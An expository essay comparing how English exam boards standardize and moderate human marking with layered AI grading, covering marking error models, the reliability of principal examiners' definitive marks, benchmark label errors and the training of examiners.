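# What exam moderation and marker standardization research implies for layered AI grading

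## How exam boards organize marking, and what a layered AI grader is

In public exams, standardization is the training and checking that gets many examiners to mark to one standard. In moderation, an exam board re-marks a sample of work that a school or an examiner has already marked and, if the original marks are out of line with the standard, adjusts the marks for the whole batch. Boards need these procedures because thousands of examiners mark answers to the same questions within a few weeks, and a student's grade should not depend on which examiner marked the paper. Researchers have spent decades measuring how much examiners still differ after training and how often the checks miss a poor marker.

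AI developers now have a similar problem. Because human graders are slow and expensive, they use language models called AI judges to grade work, most often the output of other language models. AI judges make mistakes too, so some researchers add a second model, a meta-judge, to check the judge's verdicts, and people may then check a sample. This structure resembles an exam board's hierarchy, but whether it behaves like one is an empirical question.

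### From exam hall to grade

England is a convenient case because its regulator, Ofqual (the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation), publishes a good deal about marking. Students there take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and four exam boards set and mark nearly all of them: AQA, Cambridge OCR, Pearson and WJEC. Ofqual (2025) counted more than 17 million scripts in the summer 2025 exams, where a script is one student's answers to one question paper. The boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them. There were 1,430 question papers, so each paper had an average of roughly 50 contracts and 12,000 scripts.

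The averages cover a wide range. *Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009) notes that some exam papers are so small that one senior examiner marks everything, while a popular one may need a team of over a hundred. A team of that size has three levels. The principal examiner sets the standard and leads a group of team leaders, who each supervise a group of ordinary examiners. Most examiners are current or former teachers. They average 20 years of teaching and 10 of examining, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

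An exam board starts work on a GCSE biology paper and its mark scheme, the document that sets out what earns marks, more than a year before the exam. English boards almost never try out their questions on students in advance (Williamson, 2026, *Principles of AI use in marking*). Examiners therefore first apply the mark scheme to real answers after the exam, and its writers will not have foreseen some of those answers.

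This is why senior examiners meet before anyone else starts marking. The fullest public account of the meeting, and of most of what follows, is Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014). It draws on visits and interviews at seven boards in 2013, so its figures are old, but the sequence of steps matches Ofqual's shorter, more recent descriptions. The principal examiner, some or all of the team leaders and staff from the board read a selection of students' answers, amend the mark scheme if necessary and agree a mark for each answer. Boards call the agreed mark the "true score." "Definitive mark" is a more careful name, since on an essay question the mark is the judgment of senior people, who can be wrong. Some of these pre-marked answers become practice material, some become a qualifying test, and others become "seeds," which the board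 later hides among the answers that examiners mark. Team leaders also use the meeting to learn the standard they will have to pass on.

Boards then standardize the ordinary examiners, in person or online. In a face-to-face meeting, the principal examiner explains the mark scheme and goes through some example scripts. Each team then marks practice scripts, stopping after each one to compare marks, and the team leader keeps a record that should show the marks converging. After that, every examiner takes the qualifying test, for which most boards in 2013 used five to ten scripts. Examiners who mark too inaccurately get feedback and another set of scripts to mark. Those who still do not reach the standard do not mark that paper.

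The biology script now goes to markers who do not know whose it is or which school it came from. In 2025 examiners marked 97.7 percent of scripts on screen. For many papers, the software splits the script and sends each question to a different examiner, so no one person decides the total. AQA's *Quality assessment* gives this as one reason for its finding that on-screen marking is more reliable. But usually only one person marks each answer. Williamson notes that a second person is unlikely to look at a mark unless it comes up in a quality check or a later complaint, because boards have tight timetables and limited budgets.

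So the boards check a sample of each examiner's marking. For on-screen marking, they mainly use seeds, which are pre-marked answers that the software inserts into an examiner's queue. Seeds look like any other answer, and the software compares the examiner's mark with the definitive one. In 2013 about one item in twenty was a seed, or one in ten at the International Baccalaureate. A mark passes if it is within tolerance, which depends on the subject and could be zero in mathematics. For samples of whole scripts, the boards had agreed a maximum tolerance of 6 percent, or three marks on a 50-mark paper. An examiner who marks seeds outside tolerance has to stop until the team leader has sorted out the misunderstanding, and the board may give the work to someone else. For long essays, AQA sometimes has two examiners mark the same answer instead, and a senior examiner decides if their marks are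 too far apart. Where marking is still on paper, examiners send samples to their team leader, and the board can adjust all of an examiner's marks if they are consistently too high or too low.

Team leaders also mark scripts, and the principal examiner samples their marking. In 2013, however, most boards did not routinely check how well team leaders reviewed other examiners' marking. The exceptions were Cambridge International and OCR, whose principal examiners called in the whole sample that one examiner in each team had sent to the team leader. Ofqual recorded that the other boards assumed a team leader who marks accurately also reviews other people's marking accurately. That is plausible but may not always hold, because a person could be good at marking answers and careless at spotting somebody else's mistakes.

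When marking is nearly complete, senior examiners set the grade boundaries, which are the lowest total marks that earn each grade. They compare students' work with work from earlier years, look at statistical evidence, and adjust the boundaries if the paper was harder or easier than the last one. After results day, a school that doubts a mark can ask for a review. AQA gives the review to someone other than the original marker, and Pearson requires its reviewers to show that they can still mark to standard, using papers the principal examiner has already marked. The school can then appeal to the board. After that, it can ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed the rules, but Ofqual does not re-mark work.

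### The same journey for an AI answer

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys research on AI systems that grade graders. In its definition of meta-judging, a judge receives a prompt and an answer and produces a score or a ranking. A meta-judge receives the prompt, the answer and the judge's evaluation, and validates, corrects or criticizes that evaluation. The evaluation can be a score, a written rationale or a critique, and can come from a model or a person.

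In one of the systems in the survey, by Li and colleagues, an AI judge compares two answers a model has produced to a reasoning question, picks one and writes out its reasons. Other models, acting as meta-judges, score that verdict against a rubric with criteria such as accuracy. The system combines their scores by weighted average, by majority vote or through a discussion in which the models take on roles and try to agree. It keeps the verdict if the combined score clears a threshold and discards it otherwise.

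Li and colleagues tested this on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, using 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Precision, the share of retained verdicts that were correct, rose by more than 15 percent. This is a real gain, but precision is the easiest measure for a filter to improve, because a strict threshold can raise it while discarding many correct verdicts.

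In that experiment, the benchmark's answer key served as the top layer. Live grading has no answer key, so a person has to read some of the verdicts. Williamson describes two forms of human oversight for a hypothetical exam with an AI as primary marker. Human examiners could second-mark all or some of the answers, or experts could monitor only the statistical pattern of the marks.

The AI judge corresponds to the ordinary examiner, the meta-judge to the team leader, and whoever writes the rubric and settles the hard cases to the principal examiner. The roles don't match exactly. A meta-judge can look at every verdict, whereas a team leader sees a small fraction. Team leaders have also earned the job by marking well, but a meta-judge may be just the judge with a different prompt.

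Meta-Rewarding, a training method by Wu and colleagues that the survey also covers, gives all three roles to one model, which writes answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgments. In the last role, it compares two evaluations of the same answer in both orders, because models tend to favor whatever is in a particular position. The preferred evaluations become training data for the next version of the model. In an exam board, this would be like a candidate marking her own script and then acting as her own team leader. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the usual benchmark, still rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent, though this result should be read with some care because the benchmark uses another language model to decide who wins.

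A third group, Ma and colleagues, studied bias and found that meta-judges were about as biased as single judges, with a modest improvement in position bias. If a second layer catches some errors and leaves others mostly unchanged, it would help to know which errors it catches.

### A basic model of marking error

The simplest useful model splits a mark into three parts:

observed mark = quality of the work + marker severity + marker-by-script error

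A script's quality is the same whoever marks it. Each marker has a single severity value that applies to every script they mark, negative for a harsh marker and positive for a lenient one. The last term covers anything else that affects the mark this marker gives this script, such as a misread sentence, a lapse of attention, or an unusual fondness for the student's example.

Suppose an essay deserves 20 marks out of 30 and an AI judge is lenient by 2. Four runs of the judge give 25, 20, 19 and 24. Apart from the leniency, their errors are +3, −2, −3 and +2. These cancel, so the average is 22, and more runs would not bring it closer to 20.

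The leftover errors usually don't cancel exactly, but their average shrinks at a predictable rate as runs are added. If they have a standard deviation of 3 marks and are independent from run to run, the average of *n* runs has a random error of 3/√*n* marks. The typical distance from the right mark (the root mean square) is then √(2² + 9/*n*) marks.

| Runs averaged | Random error (marks) | Typical distance from the right mark |
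|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Most of the benefit comes early, and there is a floor at 2. Even this overstates the benefit of running one model repeatedly, because part of the marker-by-script error is likely to be stable. A judge that marks an essay down for its layout will probably do so on every run, and averaging the runs cannot remove that error.

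Using different markers helps only up to a point, because each marker's severity has a personal part and a part that the whole team shares. Using a panel, or sending a script's questions to different examiners, averages out the personal parts but leaves the shared part unchanged, however large the panel is. The shared part could come from a principal examiner's generous standard in an exam team, or from similar training data among AI judges.

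Checking against a reference may not expose a shared error either. Suppose an essay deserves 20 but the principal examiner gives it 22, which becomes its definitive mark. A marker who also gives 22 is two marks too generous but passes the seed, because a seed measures how far an examiner's mark is from the principal examiner's. Similarly, a meta-judge that shares the judge's leanings may not catch the errors they cause.

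Exam boards have one partial remedy for a bias that all their examiners share. They set grade boundaries after the marking, so if every examiner on a paper gave two marks too many, the boundaries could rise by two and the grades would come out about right. An AI judge with a fixed pass mark has no such step. The remedy only works when the bias is the same for every script. If markers overrate long answers, raising the boundaries favors long-winded students at the expense of concise ones.

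### Consistency, agreement and validity

People who call a grader "reliable" may mean different things. The narrowest meaning is consistency, which is giving the same work the same mark each time. AI graders are not guaranteed to be consistent. Williamson notes that older scoring engines, which compute a mark from fixed features of the text, always give the same answer the same mark, while systems built on large language models may not.

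Classical test theory defines the reliability of a set of marks as the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the students. Suppose the quality of the essays has a standard deviation of 6 marks, and the judge's random error is 3 as before. Reliability is then 36/(36 + 9), or 0.80, and averaging four runs raises it to 0.94. The judge still gives every essay two marks too many, but this doesn't change the reliability because the bias is the same for every essay.

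Agreement with a reference is a harder test because it compares a judge's marks with someone else's, so a judge who is lenient by 2 will fail it if the reference is sound. Williamson, following the assessment researcher Tom Bramley, reserves "accuracy" for questions with an objectively correct mark. An essay question may have a range of legitimate marks. The definitive mark is then one defensible choice from that range, and "agreement" with the principal examiner is the better term. This also complicates the error model, because "quality of the work" sounds like a measurable fact. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but the quality of a history essay is closer to what well-informed examiners would settle on if they had unlimited time.

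Marks are valid if they reflect what the exam is supposed to assess. A judge that scored history essays purely by length would be perfectly consistent, and it might even agree fairly well with human examiners, since students who know more tend to write more. But it would not be assessing history, and once students found out, they would pad their essays and the agreement would fall sharply. Williamson accordingly treats agreement with human marks as insufficient evidence of validity. High agreement can even be the wrong target. An AI marker meant to improve on human marking, rather than reproduce it with its flaws, should sometimes disagree with the examiners, and somebody has to work out which mark was right.

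Williamson cites an observation by Paul Newton, another assessment researcher, that the public tolerates random marking error more readily than bias. Random error can affect anyone, while bias looks like the favoritism that exams are meant to prevent. Averaging many runs of an AI judge reduces random error but leaves the bias, which the public is less willing to accept.

### What Ofqual permits

In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards and other awarding organizations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) gave two kinds of reason in its policy paper on AI. The first is that the rules require human judgment in marking decisions. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, this follows from the definition of an assessor, which begins with the words "a person." The second is the risk of bias, inaccuracy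 and marks that nobody can explain.

The position was the same in January 2026. In *Using AI in marking* (2026), a post on Ofqual's blog, two Ofqual staff called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking." The working paper that Williamson published the same day extends the prohibition to AI as a "sole or primary" marker, but is notably positive about using AI to check human marking. Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children, includes Ofqual's statement that its approach "remains the same."

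One of Ofqual's two sorts of reason is evidence about inaccuracy and bias, which can change with each generation of models. Williamson asks for such evidence separately for each qualification. The other is a rule requiring a human judgment. No test result will satisfy that rule, so Ofqual would have to rewrite it to remove the requirement.

The regulator in effect favors reversing the AI developers' stack, so that people do the marking and a model checks their marking. Some of that checking would be meta-judging in the survey's sense, which includes evaluating judgments made by humans. If the model instead marks the answer without seeing the examiner's mark, and the board investigates where the two differ, the model is a second marker.

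## How accurate the top examiner's marks are

Boards train, test and correct every examiner against the principal examiner's definitive marks, so a mistake in those marks spreads further than a mistake by any other examiner. An ordinary examiner who is harsh on a certain kind of answer affects a few hundred scripts, but a principal examiner who is harsh on it can affect all 12,000 scripts on an average paper. Boards will then count the harsh marking as correct when they monitor examiners.

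Since grade boundaries can absorb uniform harshness, the damaging errors are selective ones, such as undermarking essays that take an unusual line.

### A seed with the wrong mark

Suppose an essay deserves 14 marks out of 20, but the principal examiner gives it 12. The essay then becomes a seed with a tolerance of one mark. Four examiners mark it, each with a fixed severity and no random error.

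| Examiner | Mark given | Difference from the definitive mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 14 | +2 | Fails as lenient |
| Lenient by 1 | 15 | +3 | Fails as lenient |
| Severe by 2 | 12 | 0 | Passes |
| Severe by 3 | 11 | −1 | Passes |

The seed fails the two examiners whose marks are closest to 14 and passes the two whose marks are furthest from it. The team leader then tells the accurate examiner that she is two marks too generous. If she takes the advice, she will undermark the students she marks next.

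One seed with a wrong definitive mark does limited harm, because each examiner meets many seeds. It can also be detected, since good examiners will tend to fail it by deviating from the definitive mark in the same direction. *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (Dhawan and Bramley, 2013) reports this pattern in real marking, from a study of eight OCR papers from June 2011, four with long answers and four with short ones. On one script from a 90-mark paper, almost all the markers gave less than the definitive mark. Most markers also disagreed with the definitive mark on a script from another long-answer paper.

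Dhawan and Bramley then built an alternative standard by taking the most common mark for each question and adding these up. On the short-answer papers, this total was always within two marks of the definitive one. On the long-answer papers, the two totals differed by more than three marks for about a quarter of the seeds, and the tolerance on three of those four papers was four. Examiners' marks were also less spread out around the new standard, by 11 to 17 percent on the long-answer papers. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the new standard came from the same marks.

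Whole teams can disagree with their principal examiner too. For *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues recruited teams of up to eight examiners for 23 papers. Everyone on a team, including the principal examiner, marked the same 100 scripts. In mathematics, the teams' average marks were within about half a percent of the principal examiner's. On one history paper at AS level, which is halfway to the A level, five examiners were more generous than their principal examiner by an average of 11 percent of the paper's marks. On one GCSE English literature paper, the team was harsher by 6 percent.

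The teams may have misunderstood the standard. But Holmes and colleagues also point out that the principal examiners were marking about eight months after the exam, and that their own standard may have changed. We cannot tell who was right from how many examiners agreed with each other.

### One principal examiner against many ordinary ones

An analysis that OCR's parent organization published in 2019 compared the definitive mark for each seed with an outside criterion, the mean and the median of ordinary examiners' marks. It covered 10,786 seeds from 724 GCSE, AS and A level papers between 2015 and 2018. At least five ordinary examiners had marked each seed, and a typical paper had 21 examiners and 15 seeds. The analysis used only each examiner's first attempt at a seed and included marks from examiners whom the board later stopped from marking.

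Each kind of mark was judged by how well it correlated with the same students' results in all their other exams that session. Students who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, and random marking error weakens that relationship. A mark that predicts the other results better therefore probably contains less error.

The average correlation was 0.761 for the definitive marks and 0.778 for the mean of the ordinary examiners' marks, a gain of just under 0.02. The median did almost as well as the mean. The gain from using the mean was 0.005 in science and mathematics, 0.010 in modern languages, and 0.027 in the remaining subjects, which include the humanities.

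He also drew 500 random groups of ordinary examiners at each size from one to five. Single examiners predicted the other results noticeably less well than the principal examiner did. Groups of two did slightly worse than the principal examiner, and groups of three or more did better. By this measure, a principal examiner is worth between two and three ordinary examiners, which is a modest advantage for someone whose marks override everyone else's.

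### Are a student's other results a fair test?

Severity that is the same on every script doesn't affect a correlation or reliability. The 2019 analysis is therefore evidence that pooled marks put students in a slightly better order, but it can't show whether the standard is too high or too low.

A more awkward problem is that examiners could predict other results for the wrong reasons. Students with fluent prose and neat handwriting probably get good grades in other subjects too, so an examiner who rewards these qualities in history will predict a student's other grades well, even if the history is poor. Such explanations are more plausible than the author allows. The author considers one in which ordinary examiners respond more to signs of general ability, and calls such stories fanciful. But in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, by Morin, Black and colleagues, English examiners guessed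 from scruffy handwriting that a candidate was a boy who couldn't be bothered, and one examiner associated answers about football with a particular mark band.

Those examiners were senior, however, so the study gives no reason to think that ordinary examiners are more prone to it. A single ordinary examiner also did worse than the principal examiner, and the advantage appeared only with averaging, which points toward random error. But averaging leaves shared preferences in place, so some of the 0.017 could still be a reward for good handwriting.

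Two features of the data limit what the result shows. The ordinary examiners had all learned the standard from the principal examiner's marks, so the analysis did not test a group working without a leader. Seeds are also easier to mark than the average answer. Holmes and colleagues note that very difficult answers rarely become seeds, because a seed should be fairly unambiguous. A principal examiner's experience may matter more on answers too difficult to be used as seeds.

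### How closely can two good examiners agree?

The 2019 analysis also estimates a floor for disagreement. The starting point is that examiners differ more on questions that carry more marks. In Ofqual's data, the difference between an examiner's mark and the definitive mark has a standard deviation of about 0.12 times the maximum mark for the question. If the differences on separate questions are independent, their variances add up, so for a whole paper:

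standard deviation ≈ 0.12 × √(sum of the squared maximum marks)

The square root is the "root sum of squared item maxima," where an item is a question or part of one. For a paper out of 80, it is √(4 × 20²) = 40 if there are four 20-mark questions, but only √80, or about 9, if there are 80 one-mark questions.

The author put the pooled and definitive marks on the same scale and measured the average absolute difference between them on each paper. Across the 724 papers, this difference was roughly one-twelfth of the root sum, which is about 3.3 marks (40/12) for the four-question paper and about 0.7 for the 80-question paper. Since these were his two most accurate sources of marks, he argued that any two independent examiners should differ by at least that much on average.

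The estimate applies only to examiners who judge independently, because examiners who share a misreading can agree more closely than this and still be wrong. It is still a useful limit on what better training can honestly achieve. It also suggests, on rough figures, that averaging a whole team's marks removes only a small part of the distance from the principal examiner, and that the rest is a difference between one person and the group. On the four-question paper, the formula gives an individual examiner a standard deviation of 4.8 marks from the definitive mark, while the average gap of 3.3 marks between the pooled and definitive marks corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.2.

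### The chance of getting the "definitive" grade

Students receive grades, so Ofqual has converted these differences into the probability that a student gets the grade the definitive marks would have given. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (*Marking consistency metrics*, 2016) started from the mean and standard deviation of examiners' differences from the definitive mark on each question. They added these up over a paper, assumed a normal distribution, and calculated how often the difference would change a student's grade.

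Suppose the differences on a paper average zero with a standard deviation of 4 marks, and a grade is 8 marks wide. A student in the middle of the grade keeps it 68 percent of the time. A student exactly on the lower boundary keeps it slightly less than half the time. The same marking produces more wrong grades when the boundaries are closer together, so the number of wrong grades depends on the exam as well as the examiners.

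Rhead and colleagues estimated that the probability of getting the definitive grade in physics qualifications was between 0.85 and 0.96. Grades were much less accurate in English literature. Dickens's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reported from the same study that nearly half of students did not get the definitive grade on a given paper. Grades for whole qualifications are more accurate than grades for single papers because some of the errors cancel out.

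Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's update of the study used 16.4 million marking events from 2017. By then they could estimate the probability of receiving the definitive grade for 86 whole qualifications, and it ranged from 0.96 for one in mathematics to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. Consistency on comparable questions had hardly changed since 2013.

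The figure of 0.52 measures agreement with one set of marks, so it does not mean that 48 percent of the grades were wrong. The boards don't record other legitimate marks, and the update notes that the probabilities would be higher if they did. The calculation also assumes that the definitive mark is right. The 2016 report concedes that it may be wrong when most examiners prefer a different mark, so some students counted as misgraded may have received the more accurate grade.

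### Slips and differences of opinion

Morin and colleagues investigated how much of the disagreement is error in the ordinary sense, using seven groups of senior examiners, three in biology and four in English language. The examiners marked or reviewed scripts from summer 2016 that had already been through a review after results day. The researchers picked out answers on which the marks differed, asked the examiners to discuss them, and sorted the reasons for the differences into four categories. An answer could belong to more than one category.

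| Reason for the disagreement | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural error: breaking the rules of the mark scheme | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error: misreading or missing something | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty: unclear what the student meant | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty: unclear what the mark scheme rewards | 15 | 48 |

One biology student wrote that the blood, rather than the blood vessels, "vasoconstricts." Examiners who gave the mark made a slip, because they noticed the keyword but overlooked the error in how it was used. Another student wrote "mindset" where the mark scheme had "psychological effects," and examiners could reasonably disagree about whether that was close enough. In English, a candidate writing a persuasive piece proposed to supply a small city with clean water for £500, and the mark scheme did not make clear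 whether candidates should lose marks for a silly claim.

These answers were unusually difficult, so the counts don't represent marking in general. The counts are also somewhat circular because the principal examiner helped decide which marks were outside the acceptable range. Still, the difference between the subjects is large. Examiners could settle many of the biology disputes by paying more attention, but in English they could all read carefully and still disagree.

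In the biology meetings, examiners argued openly with the principal examiner, who listened and took in their views. In the English meetings, senior examiners were often reluctant to admit that they had given a different mark unless it was close to the principal examiner's. Morin and colleagues describe the English principal examiner as a kind of "ultimate arbiter." If standard-setting meetings work the same way, a mark agreed by six people may reflect little more than one person's judgment. A second opinion would also be most useful in English.

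### One authority or a consensus

Exam boards have good practical reasons to have a single authority. They need seeds on the first day of marking, before the ordinary examiners have marked anything, and they need someone to settle disputes consistently.

A consensus mark can be a poor guide when examiners disagree about what deserves credit. Suppose half the team would give a vivid but badly spelled essay 18 marks and the other half would give it 12. The mean is 15, which nobody thinks is right, and examiners still don't know how to mark the next essay of that kind. Someone has to decide how much the spelling counts. Even if that decision is debatable, applying it to all students probably serves them better than letting each examiner decide separately.

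But a principal examiner who makes a slip, such as misreading a sentence, has no special claim to be right, and 20 people are unlikely to have made the same slip. The 2019 analysis recommends starting with definitive marks and, in the rare cases where the ordinary examiners consistently disagree with one, replacing it with the mean of their marks, after excluding any wildly inaccurate marker. The board would not need the principal examiner's consent. Boards currently ask principal examiners to reconsider such marks, but according to the analysis, they can be unwilling to change their minds.

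Replacing the principal examiner's mark is a sensible way to correct slips, but doing so over a difference of opinion would change the standard after examiners had marked thousands of scripts. It would be better to leave rulings on the mark scheme to the principal examiner and use the pooled marks to check how he or she applied it. If most of the team disagrees with a seed's mark, the board should stop using that seed until somebody has found out why.

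### The human labels behind AI judges

AI developers usually test a judge against labels from people, which serve as the definitive marks. These labels are often less certain than a reported agreement rate suggests. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, two expert annotators independently labeled 100 responses. Their agreement was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's agreement with the first expert, on a larger sample, was 0.52. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports agreement of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge, although on only 30 items. A judge with scores like these may be about as good as a person, or it may be better or worse, and one annotator's labels are not enough to tell which.

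Some labels are simply wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for errors in seven benchmarks, including four that developers use to test AI judges: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They collected answers from 114 models and fitted this equation to each item:

probability of matching the label = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

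Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so *c* is the floor, roughly the chance of matching by guessing. The ceiling, *d*, is the chance that an extremely strong model would match the label. Stronger models should match a sound label more often than weaker models do, and a wrong label less often. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item when the ceiling of 0 fitted better.

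Eighty-one percent of the flagged items had a wrong label or no single right answer, compared with 3 percent of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent of the labels were wrong. The label for one question about Japanese business etiquette favored an answer that said women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Some errors came from mechanical rules used to build the benchmark, and others from older datasets that its makers had copied without checking.

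One weakness of the audit is that a language model, GPT-5.4, combined the verdicts of several strong models to decide which labels were wrong. If the strong models shared a mistake, a good label would count as bad. The number of errors found also depends heavily on which models must confirm them. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an audit of human preferences between chatbot answers, one model confirmed errors in 191 of 450 suspicious pairs, but only 38 remained when three models from different companies all had to agree.

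Land and Bikel also found a highly ranked AI judge that resembles the severe examiner who passes the bad seed. The judge, Skywork-Reward V2, matched 78 percent of the labels they had identified as wrong, while similar models matched 38 percent. Its training data may have included the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either way, it scores higher by repeating the answer key's mistakes.

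### When a panel's dissent should reopen a label

Disagreement with a label is most informative when it comes from the strongest graders. Land and Bikel also ranked items by how many of the 114 models disagreed with the label, and 73.5 percent of the top 200 labels were wrong. When they counted only the ten strongest models, the figure rose to 91.5 percent. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), people settled disputes over labels without knowing which judge had given which verdict. They sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed JudgeBench items and with JEV, a much cheaper judge, on one.

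A unanimous panel of AI judges can still be wrong, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes its title from this problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of the 84 errors that another judge had made with high confidence. When a panel rejects a label, a developer can't tell from the votes whether the label is wrong or the models have made the same mistake.

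When a panel disagrees with a label, it is better to re-check the label than to change it automatically. Suppose 50 labels in a set of 1,000 are wrong, and a good panel objects to 40 of them and to 30 of the 950 correct ones. Replacing every disputed label with the panel's verdict would fix 40 labels and spoil 30. Having people re-mark the 70 disputed items could fix the 40 without spoiling the other 30.

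Re-examining disputed labels can go wrong too. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, the researchers labeled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every label on which the judge disagreed. They reported that the judge agreed with 94 percent of the resulting labels. Since they left the other labels alone, the re-examination could raise the agreement but not lower it. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), the people reviewing disputed labels saw two models' reasons. If the reviewers could not agree, the decision went to a vote in which the models had two of the five votes, much as if examiners who had failed a seed helped decide whether it was fair.

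Labels that nobody disputes also need some checking. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to mistaken students, people re-examined 100 random cases on which two AI judges had agreed, and overturned the judges' label in 10 of them.

A developer should therefore reopen a label when several strong judges from different developers reject it and prefer the same alternative. At least two people should then re-mark the item without seeing the old label or the judges' reasons. The developer should mix in undisputed items so that the markers can't tell which ones are in question. If the markers agree, their answer becomes the label. If careful markers still disagree, the item has no single definitive mark, and the developer should either accept both answers or drop the item from the test.

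## How a marking standard is passed down through team leaders

A principal examiner's marks help students only if the other examiners on the paper can reproduce them. On a large paper, the principal examiner explains the standard to the team leaders, who explain it to their teams. At least for experienced examiners, experiments give little support to exam boards' long-held assumption that this works best face to face, with plenty of discussion. The experiments mostly leave open the more worrying possibility that each team leader passes on a slightly different standard.

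### Inside a standardization meeting

*Marking time*, Elliott's Oxford doctoral thesis, records five day-long meetings for A-level English and history papers. The most traditional one took place in a London hall with a round table for each team. The principal examiners had met the team leaders the day before and asked whether they could justify the mark on each sample script, since the team leaders would have to do so at their own tables. In the morning, the principal examiners took the whole room through four scripts, explaining the mark for each, with no formal opportunity for questions. The team leaders then went through two more scripts with their teams. After that, the examiners marked scripts themselves and defended their marks before hearing the agreed ones.

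The meetings spent surprisingly little time on the mark scheme. A senior examiner went through it in detail with everyone for only one of the four papers. Examiners learned the standard mainly from marked examples and from what their team leader said about them.

Team leaders had a lot of freedom in how they passed down the standard. At the history meeting, the chief examiner told the room to "accept what God is doing," meaning the principal examiners. One team leader then assured her table that she wouldn't scream at them over a mark or two. A team leader on another paper admitted that the senior examiners had hesitated over a script, but he still had to defend their mark against his team's objections. On the smallest paper, the principal examiner listened to objections and changed his mark.

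Elliott studied what people said, not how accurately they marked afterward. But markers at two tables could plausibly leave the same hall with different ideas of what deserves 15 marks.

### Do meetings make marking more accurate?

A briefing doesn't guarantee agreement among examiners. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking describes a 1962 study in which 19 examiners marked the same English script ten days after their briefing. Their marks for the essay ranged from 24 to 54 percent.

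One theory was that examiners would agree more if they formed a "community of practice," a group whose members learn from each other and share unwritten knowledge. A meeting where examiners reach decisions together should then work better than one where the principal examiner dictates them. Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004) tested this with GCSE history examiners in *What makes marking reliable*. One group attended a hierarchical meeting, where the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme. Another attended a consensual meeting, where the examiners discussed the mark scheme and even changed it. A third group had no meeting. All three groups marked a sample of scripts before and after this stage, and their reliability did not differ significantly.

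*'Tools for the trade'* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002), a conference paper by the same researchers, gives a likely reason. The examiners had already marked another paper from the same history exam that summer, so they may have had little left to learn. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (AlphaPlus, 2014), a review for Ofqual, raises this as a general problem with such experiments. Skilled examiners have years of earlier standardization, and leaving out one meeting does not remove its effects. The history experiment also recruited only 45 examiners, so it could have missed a small benefit.

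In a second experiment, Baird, Greatorex and Bell varied the marked examples given to GCSE English examiners. English mark schemes group marks into bands, each with a description of the work that belongs in it. One group of examiners received no examples, another received examples from the middle of each band, and a third received examples that had only just reached the band. The average size of the errors did not differ significantly between groups, but the choice of examples affected severity, with the middle-of-band group marking more severely than the other two. Perhaps these examiners took a typical essay as the minimum for its band and put weaker essays in the band below.

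Examiners value meetings highly. In Greatorex and colleagues' survey of 35 of the history examiners, meetings received an average rating of 6.25 out of 7, the same as the mark scheme and well above the 5.17 for discussion with other examiners. One examiner, who had nobody to phone with questions during the experiment, called it a "very isolating experience." But these ratings are poor evidence that meetings make marking more accurate. AlphaPlus describes a study by Ute Knoch in which about 70 percent of markers either liked feedback that had not improved their marking or disliked feedback that had.

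Later experiments mostly suggest that experienced examiners can do without the meeting. In an experiment published in 2008, Cambridge Assessment, OCR's parent organization, gave each AS biology examiner two of three kinds of training: a meeting, personal feedback and feedback written in advance. Most combinations reduced the size of errors, but a meeting alone did little for experienced examiners. The groups differed in reliability from the start, so it is hard to say which training was best. In an American experiment that AlphaPlus reviews, online and face-to-face training produced marking of similar quality, but face-to-face training took about three times as long.

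Meadows and Billington report one clear result on the other side, a study by Breland and Jones in which examiners who marked together at a conference reached a reliability of 0.75, compared with an average of 0.62 for examiners working at home. However, table leaders trained and monitored the conference group, while the home group received written instructions by post and no monitoring. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of meeting, training and monitoring, and the meeting may account for only part of it.

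### What new examiners gain

New examiners have more to learn, so a meeting should help them more. Cambridge Assessment tested this with 24 psychology examiners in an experiment published in 2010. Twelve had marked other A-level psychology exams and twelve had never marked an exam. Half of each group attended a meeting. Everyone received the same written explanations of the marks, practiced on the same answers and had a phone call with the team leaders. The examiners then marked the questions they had practiced on and very similar new ones.

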